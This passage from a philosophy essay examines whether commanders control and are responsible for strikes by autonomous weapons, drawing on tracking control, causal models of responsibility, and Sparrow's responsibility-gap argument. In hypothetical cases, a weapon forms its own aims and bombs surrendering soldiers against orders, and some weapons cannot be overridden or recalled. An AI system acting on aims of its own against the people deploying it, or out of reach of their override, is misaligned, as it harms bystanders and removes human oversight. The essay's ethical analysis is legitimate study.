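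Vetoes also have a drawback. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which more than one person is responsible for the same outcome, which may lead each to blame the others. They prove that when two people decide in turn, the only way to rule out shared responsibility is to make one of them a dictator. That is a lot to accept just to avoid sharing responsibility. If Alvarez and Brandt are both responsible, the families of the dead can demand a justification from either, which is better than having no one to ask.

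In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees require less power over the outcome. A person is responsible if she contributed causally to it and had an alternative that made such a contribution less likely. They chose their test of causal contribution over Lewis's counterfactual dependence because theirs can handle overdetermination. Their account still leaves voids, where no one is responsible for the outcome. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each is equally likely to go to either place, and they go to different ones. Neither could have made missing each other less likely, so neither is responsible for it. We can accept this because both were trying to meet, but Alvarez and Brandt were trying to destroy the compound, and each could have withheld an order.

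## Ways to repair the definition

Alvarez and Brandt fail to meet Himmelreich's definition because its no-order conditional requires that there be no strike without the commander's order. Work on responsibility and causation suggests several ways to change or drop this conditional. A good repair should count both commanders as having control when their orders arrive together, but only Alvarez when Brandt is on standby, ready to order the strike at 5:55 if she has not. A harder test is the case where Brandt's order reaches the weapon a second after Alvarez's and has no effect.

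### A finer description of the strike

We could say that if Alvarez had kept silent, the order from Brandt, who was on standby, would have produced a different strike. On that view, the actual strike would not have occurred without Alvarez's order, so it satisfies the no-order conditional.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, describe this difference as one between consequence-particulars and consequence-universals. A consequence-particular includes the causal route that produced it, so a different route makes a different consequence-particular. A consequence-universal, such as the fact that the compound lies in ruins, can come about by many routes. The repair gives Alvarez control over the consequence-particular.

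This makes the no-order conditional easier to satisfy but the order conditional harder. If a headwind had sent the drone up another valley, the causal route would have been different, and so would the consequence-particular. Alvarez's order would therefore not produce this very strike in all relevantly similar situations. We can avoid the problem with a less detailed description, such as "a strike that the weapon launched on Alvarez's order". Such a strike follows her order whatever the wind. The description also handles Brandt's late order, since the weapon did not launch on it. But a strike launched on Alvarez's order cannot occur without her order, so the no-order conditional is now trivially true. Whether the strike satisfies the definition then depends only on whether the weapon launched on her order, which is a question about causes.

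The families of the dead also care that people died, not how. But control over a specific outcome may not bring control over the more general outcomes it entails. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan is too close to stop it from hitting the city, but she uses a weapon to deflect it to a less populous part. Joan may well be responsible for the missile's hitting this district rather than another, but she does not seem to be responsible for its hitting Washington. Similarly, Alvarez might control which strike destroys the compound without controlling whether any strike does.

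### Holding other people's actions fixed

Peter van Inwagen holds that people are responsible only for states of affairs they could have prevented, which would explain why Joan is not responsible for the bombing of Washington. Fischer and Ravizza reject this because of a case like Brown's, in which Sam shoots the mayor of his own accord while a device Jack put in his brain stays idle. Sam is surely responsible for the mayor's death, though he could not have prevented it. Robert Heinaman proposed that people are responsible for whatever their knowing and intentional acts help to explain. This covers Sam, but Fischer and Ravizza object that it also covers Joan, because her act helps to explain the bombing as much as Sam's helps to explain the mayor's death.

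To separate Sam from Joan, they divide the sequence leading to a consequence into two stages. The first runs from the agent's deliberation to a bodily movement and must be responsive to reasons, as in their theory of actions. The second runs from the movement to the outside world and must be sensitive to what the agent does. To test this sensitivity, we imagine that the agent acts differently and ask whether the consequence still occurs. We keep the same type of process and add no "triggering event" that did not actually happen. A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to the consequence, such as another assassin's shot or lightning that sets a house on fire.

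When we imagine that Sam does not pull the trigger, we must therefore leave Jack's device idle, so the mayor survives. When we imagine that Joan does not use her weapon, we keep Elizabeth's launch because it really happened, so the missile still hits Washington.

The same test gives the right result for the standby commander. Brandt's order at 5:55 is a triggering event that never happened, so we leave it out, and then there is no strike without Alvarez's order. This repair is still a form of tracking, because it keeps both conditionals and only restricts the situations in which we evaluate them, much as Nozick did when he held the grandmother's method fixed. The drawback is that control no longer includes the power to prevent. Alvarez controls, in this sense, whether the weapon bombs the compound, even though she could not have prevented the bombing.

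When both orders arrive together, however, Brandt's order actually happened, so it stays in place when we remove Alvarez's, and the strike still occurs. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case, in which Charlie and Betty, neither aware of the other, shoot the president at the same moment and either bullet would have killed her. They think that each assassin is at least partly responsible, and perhaps fully, though not solely. Otherwise, as with the two commanders, no one would be responsible. In two footnotes they suggest that when two sequences both operate, we should "bracket" one while we test the other. If we remove Brandt's order, the strike depends on Alvarez's, and if we remove hers, it depends on his. The other sequence need not involve a person. In an example of Ravizza's that Stump and Fischer discuss, a woman is at least partly responsible for an avalanche that destroys a camp,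 although a goat kicked a boulder that was also enough to cause it.

Bracketing can give the wrong result when Brandt's order arrives late. If we removed Alvarez's order, the strike would depend on Brandt's, so Brandt would count as controlling a strike that the weapon launched on Alvarez's order. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that we may bracket a sequence only when both sequences actually operate, and Brandt's did not. This reply is right, but it means we have to know which orders caused the strike before we can apply the test.

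Voting cases are harder to handle. Suppose eleven people vote for a candidate who needs six votes. No single vote matters if we leave the other ten in place, and the remaining vote is not enough to elect anyone if we remove all ten. One voter's choice matters only if we remove exactly five of the others, and the idea of bracketing gives us no reason to do that. *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* objects more generally that Fischer and Ravizza's theory cannot handle even fairly ordinary cases in which a consequence has joint causes.

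### Falling back on guidance control

Himmelreich could also require guidance control instead of regulative control, since guidance control doesn't require an alternative. Alvarez has guidance control over her order because it comes from her own deliberation and she would have withheld it if she had seen a good enough reason to. Brandt has the same kind of control over his order when he gives one. Neither commander's guidance control depends on what the other does.

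But this is control over the order, and the question is about control over the strike. For consequences, Fischer and Ravizza also require the second stage, so guidance control over the strike still needs the rule about triggering events and, when two orders arrive together, the bracketing. Falling back on guidance control explains why Alvarez's inability to save the compound need not excuse her, but it does not explain what connects her order with the strike. It also takes away an advantage Himmelreich had in the argument, because anyone who agrees with van Inwagen will deny that a commander controlled an outcome she could not have prevented.

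### How many changes make an order decisive?

The unanimous vote suggests a more general test: whether some set of changes to what other people did would make one person's act decisive. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a definition of causation on this idea in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation using variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. For the weapon that needs only one order, let A be 1 if Alvarez gives the order and 0 if she does not, and let B and S be defined in the same way for Brandt's order and the strike. The equation is S = A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or".

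Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate the definition. For a single factor X, it comes to this. X is a cause of an outcome if both actually occurred, and if we can set some of the other variables to values, actual or not, such that:

- (a) if X had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, and
- (b) with X as it actually was, the outcome occurs, even if we return any of the variables we did not set to their actual values.

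To show that Alvarez's order was a cause, we set B to 0, so that Brandt gives no order. A strike then occurs if and only if Alvarez orders one. The same reasoning, with A set to 0, shows that Brandt's order was also a cause.

Condition (b) deals with the late order. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock hits it first. To represent the corresponding case, we add two variables. F is 1 if the weapon launches on Alvarez's order, and G is 1 if it launches on Brandt's. It launches on his order only if it has not launched on hers, so F = A, G = B ∧ ¬F, and S = F ∨ G, where ∧ means "and". To test Brandt's order, we set A to 0. The strike now depends on his order, so (a) holds. But G was actually 0, and if we set it back to 0, there is no strike even when he orders one. So (b) fails, and his order was not a cause.

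If we had used the simpler equation S = A ∨ B, his late order would have counted as a cause. Whether one order pre-empts another therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that we should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if there is independent evidence that it was. He concludes that the two main theories in the tradition of Halpern and Pearl violate this principle. For a weapon, the evidence might be a log of which orders it received and which one it acted on.

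Chockler and Halpern use the definition to measure degrees of responsibility. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the least number of changes to the actual facts that would make the act decisive. If it is not a cause, the degree is 0. In an 11–0 vote, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before one voter became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The table gives the results for the two commanders.

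| Situation | Changes needed to make Alvarez decisive | Alvarez's degree | Brandt's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order is enough, and both arrive together | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The weapon needs both orders and receives them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brandt is on standby and gives no order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brandt's order arrives late | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

When Brandt is on standby, we only have to suppose that he gives no order, which is what actually happened, so Alvarez's degree of responsibility is 1. When his order arrives late, we have to cancel it, and that one change lowers her degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern likewise give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. To get 1/2 for Alvarez, we must rule out another way of making her decisive, which is to leave Brandt's order in place and suppose that the weapon does not launch on it. Since the weapon did not in fact launch on his order, this requires no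 change, and her degree would be 1. Chockler and Halpern mention a refinement that excludes unreasonable contingencies, and it is surely unreasonable to suppose that a working weapon fails to launch on the only order it receives. It is still odd that Alvarez's responsibility should be halved because another officer sent an order that had no effect.

These degrees measure how close each person came to being decisive. They are not shares of a fixed total, since six people can each have a degree of 1. It is doubtful that they measure moral responsibility. If a hundred commanders gave the same order and one would have been enough, each would have a degree of 1/100, but few people would accept that as an excuse. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral questions also require us to consider intentions and alternative actions, which their definition leaves out.

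They do take account of what an agent knew, through a separate notion of blame. An agent's degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Alvarez thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Brandt will order the same strike, her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9.

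Halpern and Pearl's definition is counterfactual, but it is no longer a tracking condition. Tracking concerns what would happen in situations like the actual one, whereas making a vote decisive can require very large changes. If a candidate wins by 1,001 votes to none, 500 people have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes is decisive.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect. The set may leave out other things that happened, and the test does not require us to change anyone's vote. A set containing only Alvarez's order is sufficient for the strike, and removing the order leaves nothing that would guarantee a strike. So her order was a cause, and so was Brandt's. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes are sufficient and each of the six is needed,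 so every vote was a cause. Wright's test is like bracketing, but it includes a rule about how much to leave out.

Braham and van Hees use Wright's test in their theory of responsibility. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, accepts the general approach but objects that their version cannot handle pre-emption. Their version connects people directly with outcomes and ignores the steps in between, so it cannot distinguish an order that the weapon acted on from one that came too late. It also represents people by their strategies instead of their actions. Brandt, who is on standby, has the strategy of ordering the strike if Alvarez does not. Beckers argues that Braham and van Hees must count such a strategy as a cause, which would make Brandt a cause of the strike even though he did nothing.

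Tracing the influence step by step solves the problem of the late order, because Brandt's order did not lead the weapon to launch. But it can also count an officer who refused to order a strike as one of its causes. Suppose Alvarez refuses to order the strike, and Brandt therefore orders it at 5:55. Her refusal is sufficient for his order, and his order is sufficient for the strike.

Beckers adds a comparison to prevent this. An act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the outcome by the same path or by part of that path. Alvarez's silence led to the strike through Brandt's order. If Alvarez had given the order herself, she would have caused the strike directly, and the direct path is part of the longer one, so her silence was not a cause. When she does give the order, the alternative is silence, which would have led to the strike only through Brandt. That path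 is not part of the direct one, so her order was a cause. The amended test gives the right result in all three of our cases. It compares ways of causing a strike and does not depend on whether there would have been one, so it replaces tracking with a theory of causation.

### Formal definitions for AI systems

Beckers wanted a definition of responsibility that people could apply to AI systems and that the systems could use in making decisions. He requires that the agent had control over its action, that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He assumes that AI systems meet the first condition, because anything a system does when its program runs correctly can count as under its control. Control therefore concerns only the action, and causation links the action to the outcome.

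Beckers states the condition on beliefs in terms of probabilities. An agent meets it if, by the agent's own estimate, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The second possibility matters when each commander is certain that the other will order the strike. Neither can then make the strike less likely, so no one would be responsible under a definition based only on the probability of the outcome. Beckers regards this as unacceptable. Each commander meets Beckers's condition because each could have stayed silent and so avoided causing the strike, without making it more likely.

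He gives priority to preventing the outcome because avoiding causation can be a bad aim. In one of his examples, an assassin thinks a bomb has a 0.6 probability of going off if he leaves his switch alone. Turning the switch on makes the explosion certain but, because of the wiring, lowers the probability that he will be a cause of it from 0.6 to 0.4. If he only wanted to avoid causing the explosion, he would turn the switch on and guarantee that the bomb went off.

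Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is roughly the amount by which the act raises the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raises the probability of causing the outcome, where α is a weight. Suppose that one order is enough and both commanders give it. Alvarez had thought it only 10 per cent likely that Brandt would order the strike, so by her estimate her order raised the probability of a strike from 0.1 to 1. Brandt had thought it 90 per cent likely that Alvarez would order it, so by his estimate his order raised the probability from 0.9 to 1. Her degree is therefore 0.9 + α and his is 0.1 + α. Beckers cites experiments in which people made judgments of this kind. Unless α is large, however, the definition largely excuses Brandt because he relied on a colleague to give the same order, which seems too generous.

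On this definition, the drone that killed the surrendering soldiers could itself be responsible, if by its own estimate another action would have made their deaths less likely. Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks only something we can punish can be responsible. Beckers uses "responsible" in a weaker sense, as a precondition for blame, and he suggests that designers could build systems that try to avoid becoming responsible for harm. He also sets aside forms of responsibility that need no causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. Some people would describe a commander's responsibility as this kind.

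In Beckers's models, the background conditions and the equations determine a single result, so the models fit poorly with a weapon whose response to an order depends partly on chance. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Beckers extended his account of causation to nondeterministic models in 2025. The 2026 paper uses a later version of Halpern's definition to explain automated decisions, such as those about loans, and treats overdetermination and pre-emption as the two basic patterns on which to evaluate its method. The method identifies the causes of a decision but does not settle who is responsible for it.

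### Control by both commanders together

We could also leave Himmelreich's conditionals as they are and ascribe control to the two commanders jointly. Whether this works depends on how we describe their joint order. If one order is enough, the strike occurs if and only if at least one of them gives the order. If the weapon needs both orders, the strike occurs if and only if both of them give it. Under either rule, the pair can do something that the strike tracks in all relevantly similar situations. This repair stays closest to the original idea of tracking.

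The definition of joint control has to exclude idle members. Otherwise, Alvarez and her cook jointly control everything that she controls. Requiring that no smaller group would have had control excludes the cook, but not Brandt when he is on standby. Alvarez cannot prevent the strike without him, so the smallest group with control over it includes him even though he gave no order.

We also need to ask who is responsible for the strike. Two commanders who do not know about each other hardly form a group that could deliberate or give reasons, so we need a rule for deriving each commander's responsibility from their joint control. Braham and van Hees hold that a person is responsible only if we can reasonably demand that they should have acted otherwise. We can make this demand of both commanders when they both gave the order. When Brandt did nothing, we can criticise him for having been ready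 to order the strike, but to explain why only Alvarez is responsible for it, we have to say that only her order caused it.

Halpern later revised his definition of causation in a way that resembles joint control. As Beckers explains, the revised version allows us to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. When both commanders' orders arrive together, neither is then a cause by itself, but the two jointly are a cause and each counts as part of it. If Brandt always copies what Alvarez does, however, there would have been no strike had she kept silent, so her order is a complete cause and his is not even part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour, whom Beckers quotes, describe an obedient gang who join their leader in shooting a victim, all at the same time. On the revised definition, only the leader caused the death. They call this result "morally intolerable", and it would give a defence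 to every subordinate who shot because someone else did.

### Using causes to decide what to bracket

A theory of causation cannot simply replace tracking. When the visitor with the faulty doorbell is lucky, her press causes the bell to ring, but she does not control whether it rings. Joan's case is also a problem. Suppose a model has one variable for each of two districts, and the missile hits Washington if it hits either. If we hold fixed that the missile does not hit the district it actually missed, Washington is hit only if Joan deflects the missile. So on Halpern and Pearl's definition, she caused the bombing of Washington, with a degree of responsibility of 1. On Beckers's definition she also caused it, since without her act the missile would have reached the city by a different path. She is not a cause if the model has one variable for the whole city, but it is hard to see why her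 responsibility should depend on this choice of variables.

It seems better to use causation to decide which orders to bracket. To test whether Alvarez controlled the strike, we first check that her order was a cause of it. We then bracket any separate factor that was sufficient for the strike or would have been, such as Brandt's order, and apply Himmelreich's two conditionals. When one order is enough, Alvarez passes whether Brandt's order arrives with hers, late or never. Brandt passes only when the two orders arrive together. The visitor fails because the bell rarely rings when she presses it. Joan fails because there is no separate factor to bracket. Elizabeth's launch is part of the same sequence as the deflection, and without the launch there would be no missile to deflect.

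This is still a tracking condition, but we cannot apply it until we know what caused the outcome. It therefore covers only orders already given, whereas Himmelreich's definition also covers a commander who has given none all week. That is acceptable if we are asking who is responsible for a past strike. A weapon that needs orders from both Alvarez and Brandt is still a difficult case. Brandt's order belongs to the same sequence as Alvarez's, so we should leave it in place, which means that each of them controls the strike. But if Brandt hardly ever gives such orders, Alvarez was lucky that he gave one this time, and it is more accurate to say that they controlled the strike together.

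## What a commander controls when the weapon chooses the target

In Command 1, the commander told the weapon exactly what to bomb. Armies may also want weapons that find their own targets, so Himmelreich adds a second case, Command 2. A commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and nobody stays in contact with it during the mission. The weapon identifies a possible target that it must attack immediately or not at all. It correctly classifies the target as legitimate and bombs it.

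Nothing has gone wrong, but the commander lacks robust tracking control over this bombing. The no-order conditional is true, since the weapon would have stayed at its base without her order. The order conditional is false, because in similar situations she gives the same order and the weapon bombs something else, or nothing. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Himmelreich quotes, have a simpler reason to say that she lacks control. They argue that control requires that a weapon not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

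Himmelreich replies that she controls something less specific. He distinguishes two outcomes, both of which include the weapon's deployment:

- Outcome A: the weapon bombs this particular target.
- Outcome B: the weapon bombs some target or no target.

He calls A a particular outcome and B a probabilistic outcome. If we represent each outcome by the set of possible worlds in which it occurs, the set for A lies inside the set for B. Decision theorists routinely deal with sets like B. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, chooses a range of possible results and not any one of them. B occurs whenever the commander gives the order and never when she doesn't, so she meets the control condition for B but not for A.

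### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people will feel that she is responsible for the bombing itself. Himmelreich points out that this feeling conflicts with two other claims:

1. Outcome A is not under the commander's control.
2. Without control there is no responsibility.
3. She is nevertheless responsible for A.

He calls this a trilemma because we have to give up one of the three. If we give up either of the first two, we can say she is responsible for the bombing.

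As Himmelreich reads them, Fischer and Ravizza reject the first claim because they require only guidance control. The commander's order must come from her own reasons-responsive deliberation, and the process leading from that order to the bombing must be sensitive to what she does. The same order need not lead to the same bombing in every similar situation. The first claim is also open to doubt because robust tracking is only a sufficient condition for control.

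Several groups of philosophers reject the second claim. Defenders of resultant moral luck hold that people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control. Suppose two commanders give the same order in neighbouring regions. One weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, and the other finds nobody and flies home. On this view the first commander is responsible for more, although both did the same thing. Angela Smith and others connect responsibility with a person's judgments instead of her control. They could hold the first commander responsible for the bombing if it reflects, say, how little she cared about mistakes.

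Tracing theories hold that a person can be responsible for something she did not control if it resulted from an earlier act she did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but he could have decided not to drink. Similarly, the commander could have kept the weapon on the ground. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is a different requirement.) Someone might object that a tracing theory makes her only derivatively responsible for what the weapon does. Himmelreich replies that this has little to do with autonomous weapons, because such a theory makes all responsibility derivative.

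He rejects the third claim, which lets him grant his opponents the other two. Some philosophers, whom he calls internalists, also reject it because they think people are responsible only for such things as their attitudes and what they will. He doesn't go that far, since outcome B is an event in the world. But he has to explain why the commander seems responsible for A. He argues that we intuitively see clearly that she must answer to other people, but not exactly what she must answer for. They can plausibly demand that she justify taking a risk, because she took one when she gave the order.

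### Random Killing and Failed Rescue

Himmelreich supports this with a case he calls Random Killing. A killer has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. He operates it, and victim 1 dies. He controlled whether one of the two would die, but not which one. He is obviously responsible, and Himmelreich thinks the killer's control over the wider outcome is part of the reason. It makes no difference if the killer hoped the machine would kill victim 2.

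Himmelreich adds that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" may still be true, depending on how such sentences work. This fits poorly with his answer to the trilemma, because if the corresponding sentence about the commander is true, so is the third claim. He should then reject the second claim rather than the third, at least if the second means that people must control the very thing they are responsible for. His view would be close to a tracing theory, because the commander would be responsible for the narrower outcome through her control over the wider one.

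The killer also has bad intentions, while the commander may have good ones. A second case, Failed Rescue, removes this difference. An injured climber will die unless someone rescues him, but everyone knows a rescue would be risky. The head of a mountain rescue team orders the rangers to try. The attempt fails, and the climber and one ranger die. She wanted the opposite, but people may fairly ask her to justify the attempt, and she may owe an apology to those her decision harmed. She is also to blame if she was negligent or reckless, which depends on facts such as what evidence she had and whether somebody in her position should take such a risk.

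If anything, the surrendering soldiers have a stronger claim to an answer. The climber stood to gain from the rescue, and rangers know their work is dangerous. The soldiers had nothing to gain from the patrol and had tried to stop being targets.

Himmelreich argues that the commander did not control whether the drone bombed these particular soldiers, but that she controlled a wider outcome that includes the bombing, as in Random Killing. The bombing went against her order, but Failed Rescue suggests that this does not excuse her. He concludes that lack of control does not rule out holding her responsible.

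### Is the wider outcome more than the deployment?

Once a weapon is in the air, it must either bomb some target or bomb none, so control over outcome B, as Himmelreich first describes it, is just control over whether to deploy the weapon. Sparrow never denied that commanders have this control, because his argument was about what the weapon does after it is deployed. Himmelreich does not discuss this difficulty.

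In one passage, Himmelreich describes B more narrowly, as the weapon being deployed and bombing some target. Control over this would be worth having, but the commander lacks it. Her order does not guarantee that the weapon will find anything to bomb, so the order conditional is false for B as well as for A. The problem does not show in Random Killing because the killer's machine is certain to kill someone. So it seems that the commander either controls only the deployment or does not control the outcome at all.

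Repeated use helps only a little. Suppose each attack by a weapon has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrongful. Over 50 attacks, the probability of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, compared with zero without the deployment. This is a large difference, but even the probabilistic version of Himmelreich's definition requires a probability close to 1. Reaching 99 per cent would take 228 attacks. The general in charge of a long campaign might then control whether there is at least one wrongful strike, although no commander under him does.

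This calculation also assumes that wrongful strikes occur independently of one another. The weapon might instead have a fault that makes every strike wrongful in one region out of 50 and none wrongful elsewhere. If we don't know which region that is, the chance of a wrongful strike in any one engagement is still 2 per cent. But the chance of at least one wrongful strike in 50 engagements in the same region is also only 2 per cent, because either all of the strikes would be wrongful or none would. The expected number of wrongful strikes is one with either kind of fault, and it would be strange if the commander's responsibility depended on which kind the weapon had.

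The best reply is that the commander controls a risk. Himmelreich says that some targets *might* be bombed if she gives the order, and that none would be bombed otherwise. We can take this to mean that her order exposes people to a chance of being bombed. This exposure tracks her order because it exists only if she gives it. Exposing people to this risk is also more than deploying the weapon, since a weapon patrolling an empty stretch of sea would expose nobody. The size of the risk depends on who is in the region and how well the weapon can tell them apart.

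A variant of Random Killing supports this reply. Suppose the machine usually does nothing and kills one of the two victims only twice in every hundred uses. The killer operates it once, and victim 1 dies. We would not excuse him because he controlled only whether the machine ran. He must answer for subjecting two people to a 2 per cent risk that one of them would die. The commander therefore controls something that matters morally, even though no harmful outcome tracks her order.

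### Answering for a risk

On this reading, the commander's responsibility doesn't depend on whether anyone dies. The two commanders in neighbouring regions exposed people to the same risk, so they are equally responsible for taking it. Himmelreich seems to accept this, since he says in a note that he is not claiming that results affect responsibility. Yet only one of the commanders has anyone to apologise to. Himmelreich could reply that the same responsibility can bring different duties. If two people promise to pay for any damage they cause, they are bound in the same way, even if only one of them breaks a window and has to pay.

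Sparrow would probably want more. The commander can tell relatives of the dead why she sent a fallible weapon to patrol the region, but she had no reasons for killing these men in particular, and Sparrow thinks the relatives are owed such reasons. The same is true of an officer whose artillery shell lands off target, and Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible. But he also complains that when armies use anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who is killed. Himmelreich grants something similar about autonomous weapons when he rejects the third claim of the trilemma. He and Sparrow may therefore disagree less about control than about whether it is enough, in war, for someone to answer for the risk.

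Control over a risk also makes the commander answerable, but not necessarily blameworthy. To blame her, we would have to show that she should not have taken the risk, and Himmelreich leaves open when that is so. If she chose a well-tested weapon, sent it to a suitable region and had good reason to believe it would spare anyone who surrendered, she may be able to justify her order completely, and then nobody could fairly blame her.

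Answerability may be all we can ask for when the weapon mistakes the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who reasonably made the same mistake would also have to explain himself, and might also be free of blame. But in Sparrow's original case, the machine knows that the soldiers want to surrender and bombs them anyway. A human who did that would be a war criminal, but a careful commander is not, so there is a gap in blame even if there is none in answerability. Sparrow introduces his case by asking whom we should try for the crime, and Himmelreich's argument leaves that question unanswered.

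### What the commander could foresee

Himmelreich calls the honest mistake an error of belief, because the weapon means to attack only legitimate targets but is wrong about which ones are legitimate. If it means to attack illegitimate targets, it makes an error of intent. For example, Sparrow's machine might bomb the soldiers to frighten onlookers, to try out its weapons, or to avenge robots the enemy has destroyed.

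According to Himmelreich, the difference doesn't affect the commander's control, since she takes the risk of either error when she gives the order. That leaves the epistemic condition. He thinks we should expect people to foresee more when the stakes are high and when their role is to decide on behalf of others, and both are true of a commander. He says his point that any commander can foresee mistakes also applies to errors of intent, because it does not depend on how the deployment goes wrong.

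This seems right for errors of belief, which an army can count by testing the weapon on a range. It is less clear for errors of intent. A weapon that can form new aims may form them only after months in the field, so the commander could not learn from tests how often this happens. She can still foresee that something may go wrong, but that standard is too general, because it would also make her responsible for the spoiled vaccines in the village clinic, which nobody could have connected with her order. Perhaps it is enough that she can foresee the type of harm, which here is that the weapon will kill people it should not. If so, she meets the condition for both kinds of error, although she can estimate only the risk of errors of belief.

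Simpson and Müller suggest that the difference between the two errors may matter for control after all. They conjecture that engineers and operators lose the control required for responsibility once a system can choose its own ends. They still hold the people who deployed such a system responsible for its killings, for the same reason that people who arm children are responsible for the killings those children commit.

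Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable a particular outcome can be and still belong to a probabilistic outcome that the commander controls, and the definition sets no limit. Suppose a cyclist looks up at the drone, rides into a canal and drowns. We can add this to the list of things that might happen, and the order still guarantees that something on the list will happen. However long the list is, the commander controls whether something on it happens.

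Requiring a minimum probability of harm would not solve the problem. If the killer's machine killed someone only once in a million uses and he ran it for fun, he would still be to blame for the death. A surgeon may take a risk a thousand times greater to save a patient without doing anything wrong. It seems more useful to ask whether the commander foresaw the danger or should have, and whether she had any right to expose these people to it.

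### Limits set in advance

A commander can also reduce the number of things a weapon might do. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that this is enough for meaningful human control, even if nobody can supervise or recall the weapon after launch. Some limits are physical. A drone with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The people who deploy a weapon can also choose where and when it operates and set the conditions under which it may attack.

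Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The soldiers who use it therefore have to keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. They can require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and switch off the vibration sensor where the ground is too soft for it to work. They can give the weapon a list of markings that identify what it must never attack.

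If these precautions are good enough, the weapon is what Wood calls a will-extending system. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do so. Each vehicle it destroys is one he wanted to destroy, although he did not pick it out. Wood contrasts this with software that recommends targets to human analysts, who may come to approve whatever it recommends. A human then authorises every strike but no longer really decides. So having a human approve each attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of control Wood has in mind.

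In Himmelreich's terms, such limits bring outcome B closer to outcome A. If a reliable weapon patrols a grid square that contains one tank and nothing else it could attack, the bombing of that tank tracks the order almost as well as the bombing in Command 1. The difference between ordering a strike and ordering a patrol is therefore one of degree, and it depends on both the weapon and how much the commander knows about the region.

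Some mistakes will remain. Wood says a weapon that hits a bulldozer by mistake was still under meaningful human control, because the soldier knew this could happen. He compares the soldier to someone who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians may also be inside. Using a risky tool does not mean that one has no control over it, "only that one does not control outcomes".

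The comparison is fair, but accepting it means conceding the first claim of the trilemma. If the soldier did not control whether the weapon would hit the bulldozer, Wood needs some other reason to hold him responsible for it. He attributes all the outcomes such systems bring about to the people who use them. In an earlier reply to Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) similarly holds that some human will almost always be responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. He therefore seems committed to rejecting the second claim, much as a tracing theory does. Himmelreich instead keeps that claim and holds the commander responsible only for the wider outcome.

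Wood's argument is also narrower. He assumes that the people deploying the weapon are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which are the kind of machine that worried Matthias. He also denies that machines decide or act at all. If he is right, there can be no responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense, because such a gap requires at least a minimal agent. But that would settle the matter by definition, and relatives of the dead would still want to know who was responsible.

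### Unpredictable weapons

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) argues that the unpredictability of weapons that learn does not by itself create a responsibility gap. If politicians and commanders know, or should know, that a weapon may do unpredictable harm and they deploy it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results, even if they could not predict what it would do. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share this responsibility.

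Miller thinks that control comes in degrees and that unpredictability reduces it without necessarily removing it. How much control is enough depends on the circumstances. He would worry less about a weapon that does not learn during a mission, has a small warhead and a short range, and operates over trenches that civilians left long ago. These restrictions resemble Wood's limits. But Miller still wants to prohibit weapons that no human can override, because he thinks only humans can understand and apply moral principles, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. This prohibition would cover the weapon in Command 2. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One possible reason, which Himmelreich mentions, is that staying in contact with a weapon has military disadvantages.

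Miller is right that we can object to a weapon even if somebody is responsible for what it does. It is less clear that an override is what makes a weapon acceptable. He describes a defensive weapon facing a single fast attacker near civilians. The operator could physically stop the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgment. Miller thinks deploying it might be justified in some circumstances if enough lives were at stake. An override that nobody has time to use properly adds very little to the commander's control, so most of the morally important decisions in this case come before the weapon is switched on.

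### How much risk is tolerable?

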